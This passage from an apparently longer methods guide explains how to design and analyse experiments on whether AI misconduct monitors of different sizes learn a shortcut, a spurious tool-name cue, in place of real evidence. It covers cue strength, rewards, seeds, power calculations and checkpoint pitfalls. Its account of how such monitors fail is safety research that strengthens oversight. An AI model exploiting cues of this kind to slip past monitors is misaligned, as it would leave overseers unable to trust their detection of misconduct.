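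The learning rate may need to differ between model sizes, because a value that suits one size may not suit another. Pythia's learning rates, for example, vary eightfold across its sizes. A fair procedure gives each size the same number of candidate rates and seeds, and extends the range of rates if the best one is at its edge. The study of child-scale models chose settings separately for each size using the average validation loss over three samples of the data, then confirmed the choice with new seeds.

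If `sync_bridge` marks misconduct as strongly in the validation data as in training, the learning rate that scores best may be the one that makes the monitor rely most on that name. Validation data without that correlation would favor learning rates that make the monitor rely on it less. Ordinary validation data are more realistic, since a developer who hasn't noticed a cue can't remove its correlation with misconduct, but every model size must use the same kind.

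Reasoning length can also change the apparent effect of size. On RULER, Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 3.9 points when both answered directly, but by only 0.9 points when both could first reason for up to 8,192 tokens. A token limit may also cut off one model more often than the other, and if the scoring program counts a missing verdict as wrong, it will record these cutoffs as poor detection. Qwen3 models can answer after their reasoning is interrupted, so the experimenter can force a verdict at the limit. The experimenter should still report the share of answers that reach the limit for each model size.

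### Stopping at equal steps or equal reward

A larger model usually learns more from the same examples. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found this for mathematics across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, though the efficiency gain began to shrink above 32 billion. A small and a large monitor trained for the same number of steps are therefore probably at different stages of learning.

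Suppose two monitors train on the `sync_bridge` data with a verdict-only reward, and produce these invented results:

| | Steps | Average reward | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor | 200 | 0.90 | 30 points |
| Large monitor, equal steps | 200 | 0.97 | 10 points |
| Large monitor, equal reward | 60 | 0.90 | 24 points |

When both monitors are trained for the same number of steps, the gap is 20 points, which is what a developer with this training budget would see. The gap is 6 points if training stops when each monitor reaches the same reward. This second comparison tests whether monitors that perform equally well rely on the cue to the same degree. Most of the 20-point gap here came from the large monitor's further progress. Finding out whether the small monitor would ever catch up requires training it for longer.

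Equal reward is a poor measure of equal skill when using the shortcut increases the reward. A monitor that only looks for the tool name would also get a reward of 0.90 here. It is better to report the reward separately for transcripts where the cue and label agree and those where they disagree.

The large monitor's result at step 60 may also understate how well a large model can perform after 60 steps. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Qi and colleagues, who compare only final checkpoints, warn that checkpoints from the middle of a run may perform worse because they have missed part of this reduction. The safest solution is to train the large model again with a schedule that ends at step 60. A constant learning rate would avoid the extra run, but *Structure Over Scale* reports that training with a constant schedule collapsed at a batch size of 64.

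If every model is trained until it stops improving, the stopping point depends on the test used. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1B model by SFT on 100,000 examples, accuracy on familiar kinds of problems rose until about the eighth pass through the data, while accuracy on unfamiliar kinds peaked after two to four passes and then fell.

### How much the training method matters

Shuieh and colleagues' comparison of SFT, KTO and DPO shows why a result about size may hold for only one training method. Besides the "no answer" task, it includes several other patterns planted in 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the 3B, 8B and 70B models.

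| Planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: answer found only in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Documents: right answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Mathematics: right answers all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Mathematics: right answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
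| Instructions: answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

In the first row, SFT lost 11.9 points when the share of affected examples rose, while DPO lost only 0.4. Model size mattered much less than training method, since under SFT the 8B model lost 12.3 points and the 70B model lost 10.8. In the third row, even the direction of the change depended on the method, with SFT gaining 10.5 points and KTO losing 4.9.

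These figures don't make DPO the better choice for a monitor. SFT was still slightly more accurate in the first row at 90%. As with the "no answer" task, the methods also differ in the amount of training, and the scores don't measure a cue effect. Shuieh and colleagues list one set of training settings for each method, apparently used for all three sizes, so an unsuitable learning rate could explain some of the differences between sizes.

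Cue strength may have yet another effect in reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained tool-calling models on data in which a cue in the prompt was correlated with needing a tool. The models clearly followed the cue when it matched the task in at least 80% of examples, but mostly ignored it at 70% or below. If small and large monitors have different thresholds, a test at one cue strength could miss the effect of size.

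### Should the models start equally accurate?

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to match the models' starting accuracy. The argument for matching is that a model that starts with low accuracy gives GRPO few correct answers to reinforce, as happened with Hou's one-billion-parameter model. A small monitor may rely on the cue for that reason rather than because of a limit on what it can compute.

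The argument against equalising starting accuracy is that it removes part of the effect of size, since a large model starts out more accurate partly because it is large. In statistics, the full difference is called the total effect, and the part that does not pass through starting accuracy is called the direct effect.

A developer choosing which monitor to deploy needs to know the total effect of model size, so the main experiment should leave differences in starting accuracy as they are. Testing the claim that small models lack the capacity to use the evidence also requires comparing models with matched starting accuracy, which should be an additional condition.

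Matching the monitors' starting accuracy is difficult. Suppose the cue effect is 30 points for the small monitor and 10 for the large one. Extra SFT then brings the small monitor up to the large one's starting accuracy, and after GRPO its cue effect is 18. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 8, but the extra SFT may have reduced reliance on the cue directly. Giving the large monitor the same extra SFT helps check this. Too much SFT can also leave less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model, as Qi and colleagues found.

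The monitors' starting accuracy also has to match for each combination of label and cue. Two monitors can both start at 60% overall while one correctly classifies 50% of the positives without `sync_bridge` and the other 5%. Choosing easier transcripts for the small monitor would equalise the averages but would give the two different training data.

A more direct test is to run the same GRPO training on two versions of the small model, one with a short SFT stage and one with a longer one. If their cue effects hardly differ, starting accuracy is unlikely to explain much of the gap between sizes.

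### Checklist

Before training:

- Record each model's exact release, pretraining tokens, post-training route, depth and input limit. Don't compare a distilled model with its teacher if a better pair is available.
- Count total parameters and those used per token.
- Confirm that every test transcript fits every model without truncation.
- Measure starting accuracy and the cue effect for each model, separately for positives and negatives.

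During training:

- Use the same transcripts, order, number of passes, sampled answers and reasoning limit.
- Use full fine-tuning for every size, or LoRA for every size with the same rank and target layers.
- Search the same number of learning rates with the same number of seeds, and choose between them on the same validation data.
- Save results at equal steps, then run the larger model again with a schedule that ends at the smaller one's final reward.

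When reporting:

- Give the learning rate chosen for each size and the share of answers that reached the length limit.
- Report the unmatched comparison first. Add the one with matched starting accuracy before attributing a gap to capacity.

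## Running the crossed experiment and reading its results

Once the models and their training differ only in size, the experimenter can run the crossed experiment, which covers every combination of size, training data and reward. It measures how much each factor changes the cue effect, which is the change in flag rate when a tester adds the cue. It also tests whether the effect of size depends on the other two factors.

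### The full design

| Part of the experiment | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model size | At least three, from one family and with the same post-training |
| Cue strength in the training data | 50% (matched), 70%, 90%, 99% and 100% |
| Reward | Verdict-only and evidence-based |
| Training runs | Several per combination, each with its own random seed |
| Test | One set of matched pairs, with every transcript shown with and without the cue |

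Three sizes, five cue strengths and two rewards make 30 combinations, or cells. Four runs in each would make 120.

The data versions should differ only in how strongly the cue predicts the label. The developer can start from 1,000 matched pairs and write `sync_bridge` into 1,000 of the 2,000 transcripts, with an ordinary tool name in the rest. For a cue strength of 50%, the name goes into 500 positives and 500 negatives, and for 90%, it goes into 900 positives and 100 negatives. The tasks, the class balance and the overall frequency of the name stay the same. The number of exceptions, meaning positives without the name and negatives with it, falls from 1,000 at 50% to 600 at 70%, 200 at 90%, 20 at 99% and none at 100%.

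The evidence-based reward could require the monitor to name who received the records. The training runs for both rewards should use the same number of sampled answers and training steps. Matching the runs on total computation would make these numbers differ, because a judge model uses some of the budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides GRPO's computation into sampling, updating and scoring. In its best runs, updates took about 72% of the computation with simple rule-based rewards and about 44% with a learned reward model.

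The test set needs tasks that appear nowhere in training. With 500 pairs, each monitor reads 2,000 inputs (1,000 transcripts, with and without the cue). The untrained models should take the same test.

*Spurious Tool Use* applied this kind of test to a model trained by GRPO to answer questions with tools. It added a cue to factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and then measured how often the cue prompted a pointless search on mathematics problems. One cue raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points. Penalizing each tool call that a judge model labeled unnecessary reduced that effect to zero. The experiment covered one seven-billion-parameter model with one run per condition, so it tested the effect of the reward but not of model size.

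### Why cue strength has to vary

Training only on matched data can't show whether small models are more prone to shortcuts. At a cue strength of 50%, the tool name doesn't help predict the label, so there is no shortcut to learn and models of every size may show a cue effect near zero. That would be good news for the developer, but it wouldn't show how models of each size behave when a cue is available.

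At a cue strength of 100%, following the name earns the maximum score under a verdict-only reward, so monitors of every size may learn to follow it. Differences between sizes are more likely to appear at intermediate cue strengths.

A calculation for an ideal monitor shows how large they could be. Suppose the monitor weighs the cue and the evidence according to how reliable each was in training. If its suspicion follows a normal curve, its cue effect is

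Φ(d′/2 + L/d′) − Φ(d′/2 − L/d′), where L = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the cue strength, d′ is the monitor's sensitivity to the evidence alone, and Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a given point. The table assumes that, using the evidence alone, a small monitor would be right 80% of the time and a large one 95%.

| Cue strength | Ideal cue effect, small | Ideal cue effect, large |
|---|---|---|
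| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 28 | 5 |
| 90% | 66 | 15 |
| 99% | 97 | 40 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

In this calculation, an experiment at 50% or 100% would show no effect of size, while one at 99% would show a gap of 57 points. The cue helps the small monitor more because that monitor reads the evidence less accurately. The calculation does not assume that the small monitor has any special weakness for cues.

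It is therefore worth reporting how far each monitor's cue effect exceeds the ideal one, much as Hermann and colleagues did for their networks. The experimenter can use the matched-data cells to estimate how well each size of monitor reads the evidence, then calculate the ideal cue effect from that estimate. If the small monitor's measured effect at 90% were 75 points, only 9 of those points would be excess reliance.

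Real models can change behaviour abruptly as cue strength rises. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the cue effect on one set of mathematics problems rose from 0.0 points at 70% cue strength to 11.7 at 80% and 21.7 at 100%.

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found a later rise with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with an annotation beside one option, usually the right one. The training answers were always correct. At test time, they moved the annotation to a wrong option and counted how often the models chose it. On mathematics questions, the models began to choose the wrong option often at a cue strength of about 88% for Llama, 89% for Qwen3 and 94% for Gemma.

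These models are almost the same size, so someone who tests only one cue strength could mistake a difference between families for an effect of size. The percentages also don't apply directly to a monitor, because an annotation that is right half the time is informative when there are several options, but a tool name that agrees with a yes-or-no label half the time is not.

The same experiments show why the test must include transcripts both with and without the cue, because measuring only accuracy without it would have revealed the problem on the mathematics questions but missed it on the commonsense questions. When the annotation was always right in training, the models followed it to a wrong option on 97% to 100% of commonsense questions, yet still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average without it. On the mathematics questions, accuracy without the annotation was only 32% to 41%, compared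 with 81% to 87% for models trained at a cue strength of 50%.

The experimenter should plot one curve per model size, with cue strength on the horizontal axis and a separate chart for each reward. Wang, Dong and colleagues plotted their surname experiment this way. Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend varying capacity and the share of cue-breaking examples together when testing any remedy for shortcuts. If the curves rise steeply between two of the five cue strengths, the experimenter should test another strength between them, such as 80% or 95%.

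### A worked example with eight cells

The invented results below use two model sizes, two data versions and two rewards. Cue strength is 90% in the leaky data and 50% in the matched data. Each figure is a cue effect in percentage points.

| Data and reward | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, verdict-only | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Matched, verdict-only | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Leaky, evidence-based | 22 | 14 | 8 |
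| Matched, evidence-based | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Averaging the last column gives a size effect of 6.5 points. The same calculation gives an effect of 17 points for using leaky rather than matched data, and 10 points for using the verdict-only rather than the evidence-based reward. Data have the largest effect here, and size matters mainly when the data are leaky: its effect averages 11.5 points on leaky data and 1.5 on matched data.

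Suppose one team trained a small monitor on leaky data with a verdict-only reward, and another trained a large monitor on matched data with an evidence-based reward. Their cue effects would be 40 and 5 points, and a reader who ignored the differences in data and reward would attribute the whole 35-point gap to size. Changing only the size of the first monitor would lower its cue effect by 15 points. If the first team had already switched to matched data and an evidence-based reward, a larger model would lower it by only 1 point.

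A regression puts all of these comparisons into one equation:

cue effect = b₀ + b₁S + b₂D + b₃R + b₄SD + b₅SR + b₆DR + b₇SDR + e

S is +½ for the small model and −½ for the large one. D is +½ for leaky data and −½ for matched data, and R is +½ for the verdict-only reward and −½ for the evidence-based one. The last term, e, is the variation between runs of the same cell.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
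|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 16.75 | Average cue effect over the eight cells |
| b₁ (size) | 6.5 | Small minus large, averaged over data and rewards |
| b₂ (data) | 17 | Leaky minus matched, averaged over sizes and rewards |
| b₃ (reward) | 10 | Verdict-only minus evidence-based, averaged over sizes and data |
| b₄ (size × data) | 10 | Size effect on leaky data (11.5) minus that on matched data (1.5) |
| b₅ (size × reward) | 4 | Size effect with the verdict-only reward (8.5) minus that with the evidence-based one (4.5) |
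| b₆ (data × reward) | 9 | Data effect with the verdict-only reward (21.5) minus that with the evidence-based one (12.5) |
| b₇ (all three) | 6 | The size × data term with the verdict-only reward (13) minus that with the evidence-based one (7) |

The coding of the factors affects what the coefficients mean. Many statistics programs use 0 and 1 by default. If the large model, matched data and evidence-based reward are coded as 0, the size coefficient is 1 instead of 6.5, because it then describes the effect of size only under matched data and evidence-based reward. Both codings fit the data equally well, but someone who reads the 1 as the average effect of size will be badly wrong.

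With three or more sizes, S becomes a categorical variable, or the logarithm of the parameter count if the trend looks linear. Cue strength should usually stay categorical, since the curves can jump between levels.

Interactions also depend on whether cue effects are compared as differences or as ratios. A cue effect of 5 points can shrink by at most 5 points, so any improvement looks small when measured as a difference. In the first row of the results, the small model's cue effect is 15 points larger than the large model's, or 1.6 times as large. In the last row, it is 1 point larger, or 1.2 times as large. The interaction between model size and data is still present in the ratios, but it looks smaller.

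Runs of the same cell can differ widely, and the ordinary tests for a regression assume that this variation is equal across cells. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) found very unequal variation in a crossed reinforcement-learning experiment, so it added a permutation test. It shuffled the labels of one factor within each architecture 20,000 times to see how often chance produced an interaction as large as the one observed.

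### Two sources of random variation

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples and the answers the model samples, so another seed gives a different monitor. The test transcripts are also a sample, and another 500 pairs would give slightly different results. Using more seeds doesn't make up for having too few test transcripts, or vice versa.

For the average cue effect in one cell, the uncertainty is roughly

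variance = (variance between runs ÷ number of runs) + (variance between test pairs ÷ number of test pairs)

Reliance on shortcuts can vary widely between seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data with different seeds, for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on one type of example that swapped a sentence's subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A small spread in ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a small spread in cue effects.

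Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that handles both sources at once. For a crossed experiment, it would work as follows:

1. Draw training runs at random from each cell, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. Draw test pairs in the same way, using the same draw for every monitor. Both transcripts of a pair stay together, because they share a task.
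3. Calculate the size effect from this resampled experiment.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Leaving out either source can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The difference had a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. With both, it was 0.132, which is weak evidence of any difference. (With only four runs per cell, resampling understates the variance between runs by about a quarter, so the regression's own interval is a useful check.)

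Comparisons of data or reward can be more precise than comparisons of size. Two monitors that start from the same model can share a seed and a sample of training tasks, so researchers can subtract one monitor's results from the other's for each seed. A small and a large model don't share starting weights, so their runs are harder to pair, although they still share test items.

Each new seed should change the sample of training tasks as well as their order. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reran five machine-learning tasks 200 times for each source of randomness. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance, and the search for training settings caused about as much as the starting weights did. Using the same sample for run 1 of every cell,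 another for run 2 and so on keeps the comparison between cells fair.

Adding monitor-training seeds cannot make up for having only one pretrained model per size. If the released 4B model has an unusual weakness, every run that starts from it will share that weakness. Sellam and colleagues found that the pretraining seed alone strongly affected their measure of bias. The experiment therefore compares particular released models, and a claim about size in general needs support from several sizes and preferably a second model family.

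### How many runs a five-point effect needs

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, gives the standard formula for the number of runs on each side of a comparison:

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ²

Suppose the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference (Δ) at the usual 5% significance level then requires 16 runs per side if the difference is 5 points, 44 if it is 3 points, and about 99 if it is 2 points.

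A crossed experiment gets more information from each run, because every run helps estimate every average effect. The table applies the formula to a 5-point effect in the eight-cell design, with σ at 5 points.

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| The average size effect | 4 | 32 |
| The size effect on leaky data with a verdict-only reward | 16 in two cells | 32 |
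| A difference between the size effects on leaky and matched data | 16 | 128 |
| A change in that difference between the two rewards | 63 | 504 |

Interactions take many runs to detect because they are differences between differences. However, the 10-point size × data interaction in the worked example would need only four runs per cell. With four runs in each of its 30 cells, the full design could detect an average gap of about 3 points between the smallest and largest models, or 7 points at a single cue strength.

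Is 5 points a reasonable spread? Published figures vary a great deal:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a spread of at most 0.5 points in overall accuracy for 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for seven-billion-parameter ones.
- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) found mostly 1 to 3 points for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and as much as 6.9 on code.
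- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that it would need about 11 runs per side to detect its largest effect, of 6.3 points, which implies a spread of about 5.

None of these figures is a cue effect. The closest come from Jia and Wu, who changed the annotation's wording at test time and measured how often the models still followed it. The spread was 2.9 points for Qwen3 and 19.1 for Llama. With a spread of 10 points, every run count in the table would be four times as large.

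A pilot can estimate σ, but three runs are too few for a good estimate. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31. It is safer to pool the estimate over all the pilot's cells, after checking that small models don't vary much more than large ones. Here σ is the spread between independent runs, and Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of a single run.

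### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Small models have larger cue effects at every cue strength and with both rewards | Size matters throughout the tested range. If the gap is also present at 50%, it may come from the original models. |
| The curves meet at 50% and separate as cue strength rises | Small models learn the shortcut more readily when the data offer one. Repairing the data removes most of the disadvantage. |
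| The sizes differ only with the verdict-only reward | The effect of size depends on the reward, which may pay small models more for the cue than for the evidence. |
| The whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance | Size makes no difference large enough to matter in this range. |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more runs. |
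| Large models have larger cue effects | Size makes the shortcut worse under these conditions, provided the small models learned the task. |
| Small models have little cue effect and accuracy close to chance | No conclusion about shortcuts, because the small models learned neither rule. |

The claim that model size has an effect only with a verdict-only reward requires a test of the interaction between size and reward. A size effect that is statistically significant with one reward but not the other isn't enough, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

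Showing that size makes no difference requires an equivalence test, because finding "no significant difference" with three runs per side is very weak evidence. The experimenter first chooses the largest cue effect gap that wouldn't matter in practice. A margin of 5 points, for example, means accepting up to five extra flags per 100 legitimate uses of the tool. The result passes the usual equivalence test at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the size effect lies between −5 and +5. If σ is 5 points and there is no true difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about 18 runs per side, or five per cell for the average effect in the eight-cell design.

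If larger models take the shortcut more often than smaller ones, the smaller models' accuracy needs checking. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task where the worked examples in the prompt contained a misleading pattern. Larger models picked up the pattern and were consistently wrong, while small models answered roughly at random. The small models seemed to resist the pattern only because they had learned nothing from the examples. *Spurious Tool Use* reports something similar within one model. The model learned a shortcut from cues attached to factual questions, which it was learning to answer, but not from cues attached to mathematics problems, where it barely improved.

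If the small models perform well and the larger ones still rely more on the cue, the curves may help explain why. An effect that appears only when the training data contains few exceptions would be consistent with memorisation. Comparing a model's accuracy on those exceptions with its accuracy on new ones would test this, because a model that has memorised the training exceptions will do much better on them.

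An experiment with this many comparisons will usually produce a few false positives. Before training, the experimenter should name the main comparison, such as the size × data interaction for the smallest and largest models, and treat the others as exploratory.

### Errors that can create or hide an effect of size

Leaky validation data can distort the choice of checkpoint as well as learning rate. Suppose an early checkpoint is right on 88% of transcripts where cue and label agree and 86% where they disagree, while a later one is right on 98% and 40%. On validation data with a cue strength of 90%, the early checkpoint scores 87.8% and the later one 92.2%, so the developer would keep the later one. On balanced data, the scores are 87% and 69%. If large models come to rely on the cue this heavily sooner than small ones, or never do, choosing checkpoints this way changes the apparent effect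 of size.

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) selected models using validation data with the same 95% cue strength as the training data. It then tested them on balanced data and on data with the correlation inverted. For monitors, evaluating a fixed final checkpoint avoids this selection step, and the experimenter can separately report results for the checkpoint that such validation data would select.

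The training reward is no better as a guide for choosing a checkpoint. One of Verma's search agents kept an average reward of about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. With a small validation set, the choice also depends partly on luck. A checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions scored 55.6% on 500.

Trying more settings for one model size than the other makes its best score more likely to be high by chance. If eight equally good candidates have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 7 points above the average by chance. A developer who tries eight settings for the new small monitor and one for the large baseline could therefore find a gap of that size even if the two sizes perform equally well. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds gives scores without this advantage.

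Comparing monitors at different false alarm rates is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose a cue raises suspicion by half a standard deviation in both a small and a large monitor. If the small one flags 30% of negatives without the cue, it will flag 49% with it, a cue effect of 19 points. If the large one flags only 2% without the cue, it will flag 6% with it, an effect of 4 points. The cue raises suspicion equally in both, but its effect looks smaller in the large monitor because that monitor's threshold is stricter.

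The remedy is to set each monitor's threshold on a separate set of transcripts so that all monitors flag the same share of cue-free negatives, such as 5%. If a monitor answers only yes or no, its score can be the probability of "yes" or the share of several sampled verdicts that are flags. The cue effect at the monitors' ordinary thresholds is still worth reporting because operators would experience that effect.

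Models must also produce their answers the same way throughout the experiment. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 16.7 points from training when it answered directly with its most likely words. With written reasoning switched on, the same training appeared to lower its score by 23.6 points. Sampling also adds noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores on small mathematics tests varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the seed at test time changed. Evaluating one trained monitor repeatedly reduces this noise but does not replace new training runs.

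Two sizes can't establish a trend. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained reward models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the same data. The two smaller models agreed with the reference judgments about equally often, and the largest agreed more often. With only two of these models, the conclusion about whether size helped would have depended on which two were compared. Even three sizes support a conclusion only about the range between the smallest and the largest.

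### A version for a small budget

The smallest useful version of the experiment keeps all eight cells (two model sizes, cue strengths of 50% and 90%, and both rewards) with two runs per cell, for 16 training runs in total. With σ at 5 points, it would almost certainly detect the 17-point data effect in the worked example. It would have at best about a 75% chance of detecting the 6.5-point size effect, and roughly a 50% chance of detecting the 10-point interaction between size and data.

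Training only half of the cells, with four runs in each, costs the same but is a poor bargain. Suppose the developer keeps these four:

| Cell | Cue effect |
|---|---|
| Small, leaky, verdict-only | 40 |
| Small, matched, evidence-based | 6 |
| Large, leaky, evidence-based | 14 |
| Large, matched, verdict-only | 10 |

The average size effect comes out as 23 − 12 = 11 points instead of 6.5, even though each size appears once with each data version and once with each reward. The extra 4.5 points are half of the data × reward interaction, which this design can't separate from size.

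*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) offers a sensible way to use a small experiment. Its first phase estimated average effects and two-way interactions but left out three-way interactions because the sample was small. The paper treated these results as hypotheses and drew conclusions only from effects that reappeared at full scale and in new models and data.

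For monitors, the second phase could add runs to the two leaky cells with a verdict-only reward, where a size effect is most likely to show. Fourteen more runs in each cell would bring each to 16, enough to detect a 5-point effect if σ is 5. Any money left would be best spent on a third model size in the same condition. The new runs should be analysed on their own first, because the pilot's results influenced the choice of cells.

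The smaller experiment doesn't measure how the size effect changes with cue strength, so it could miss an effect that appears only at 99%. It also can't test the three-way interaction or show that size makes no difference. Until the third size is added, it can't distinguish a trend from a peculiarity of the two models. It can still prevent the 35-point mistake, because it compares the two sizes with the same data and the same reward.
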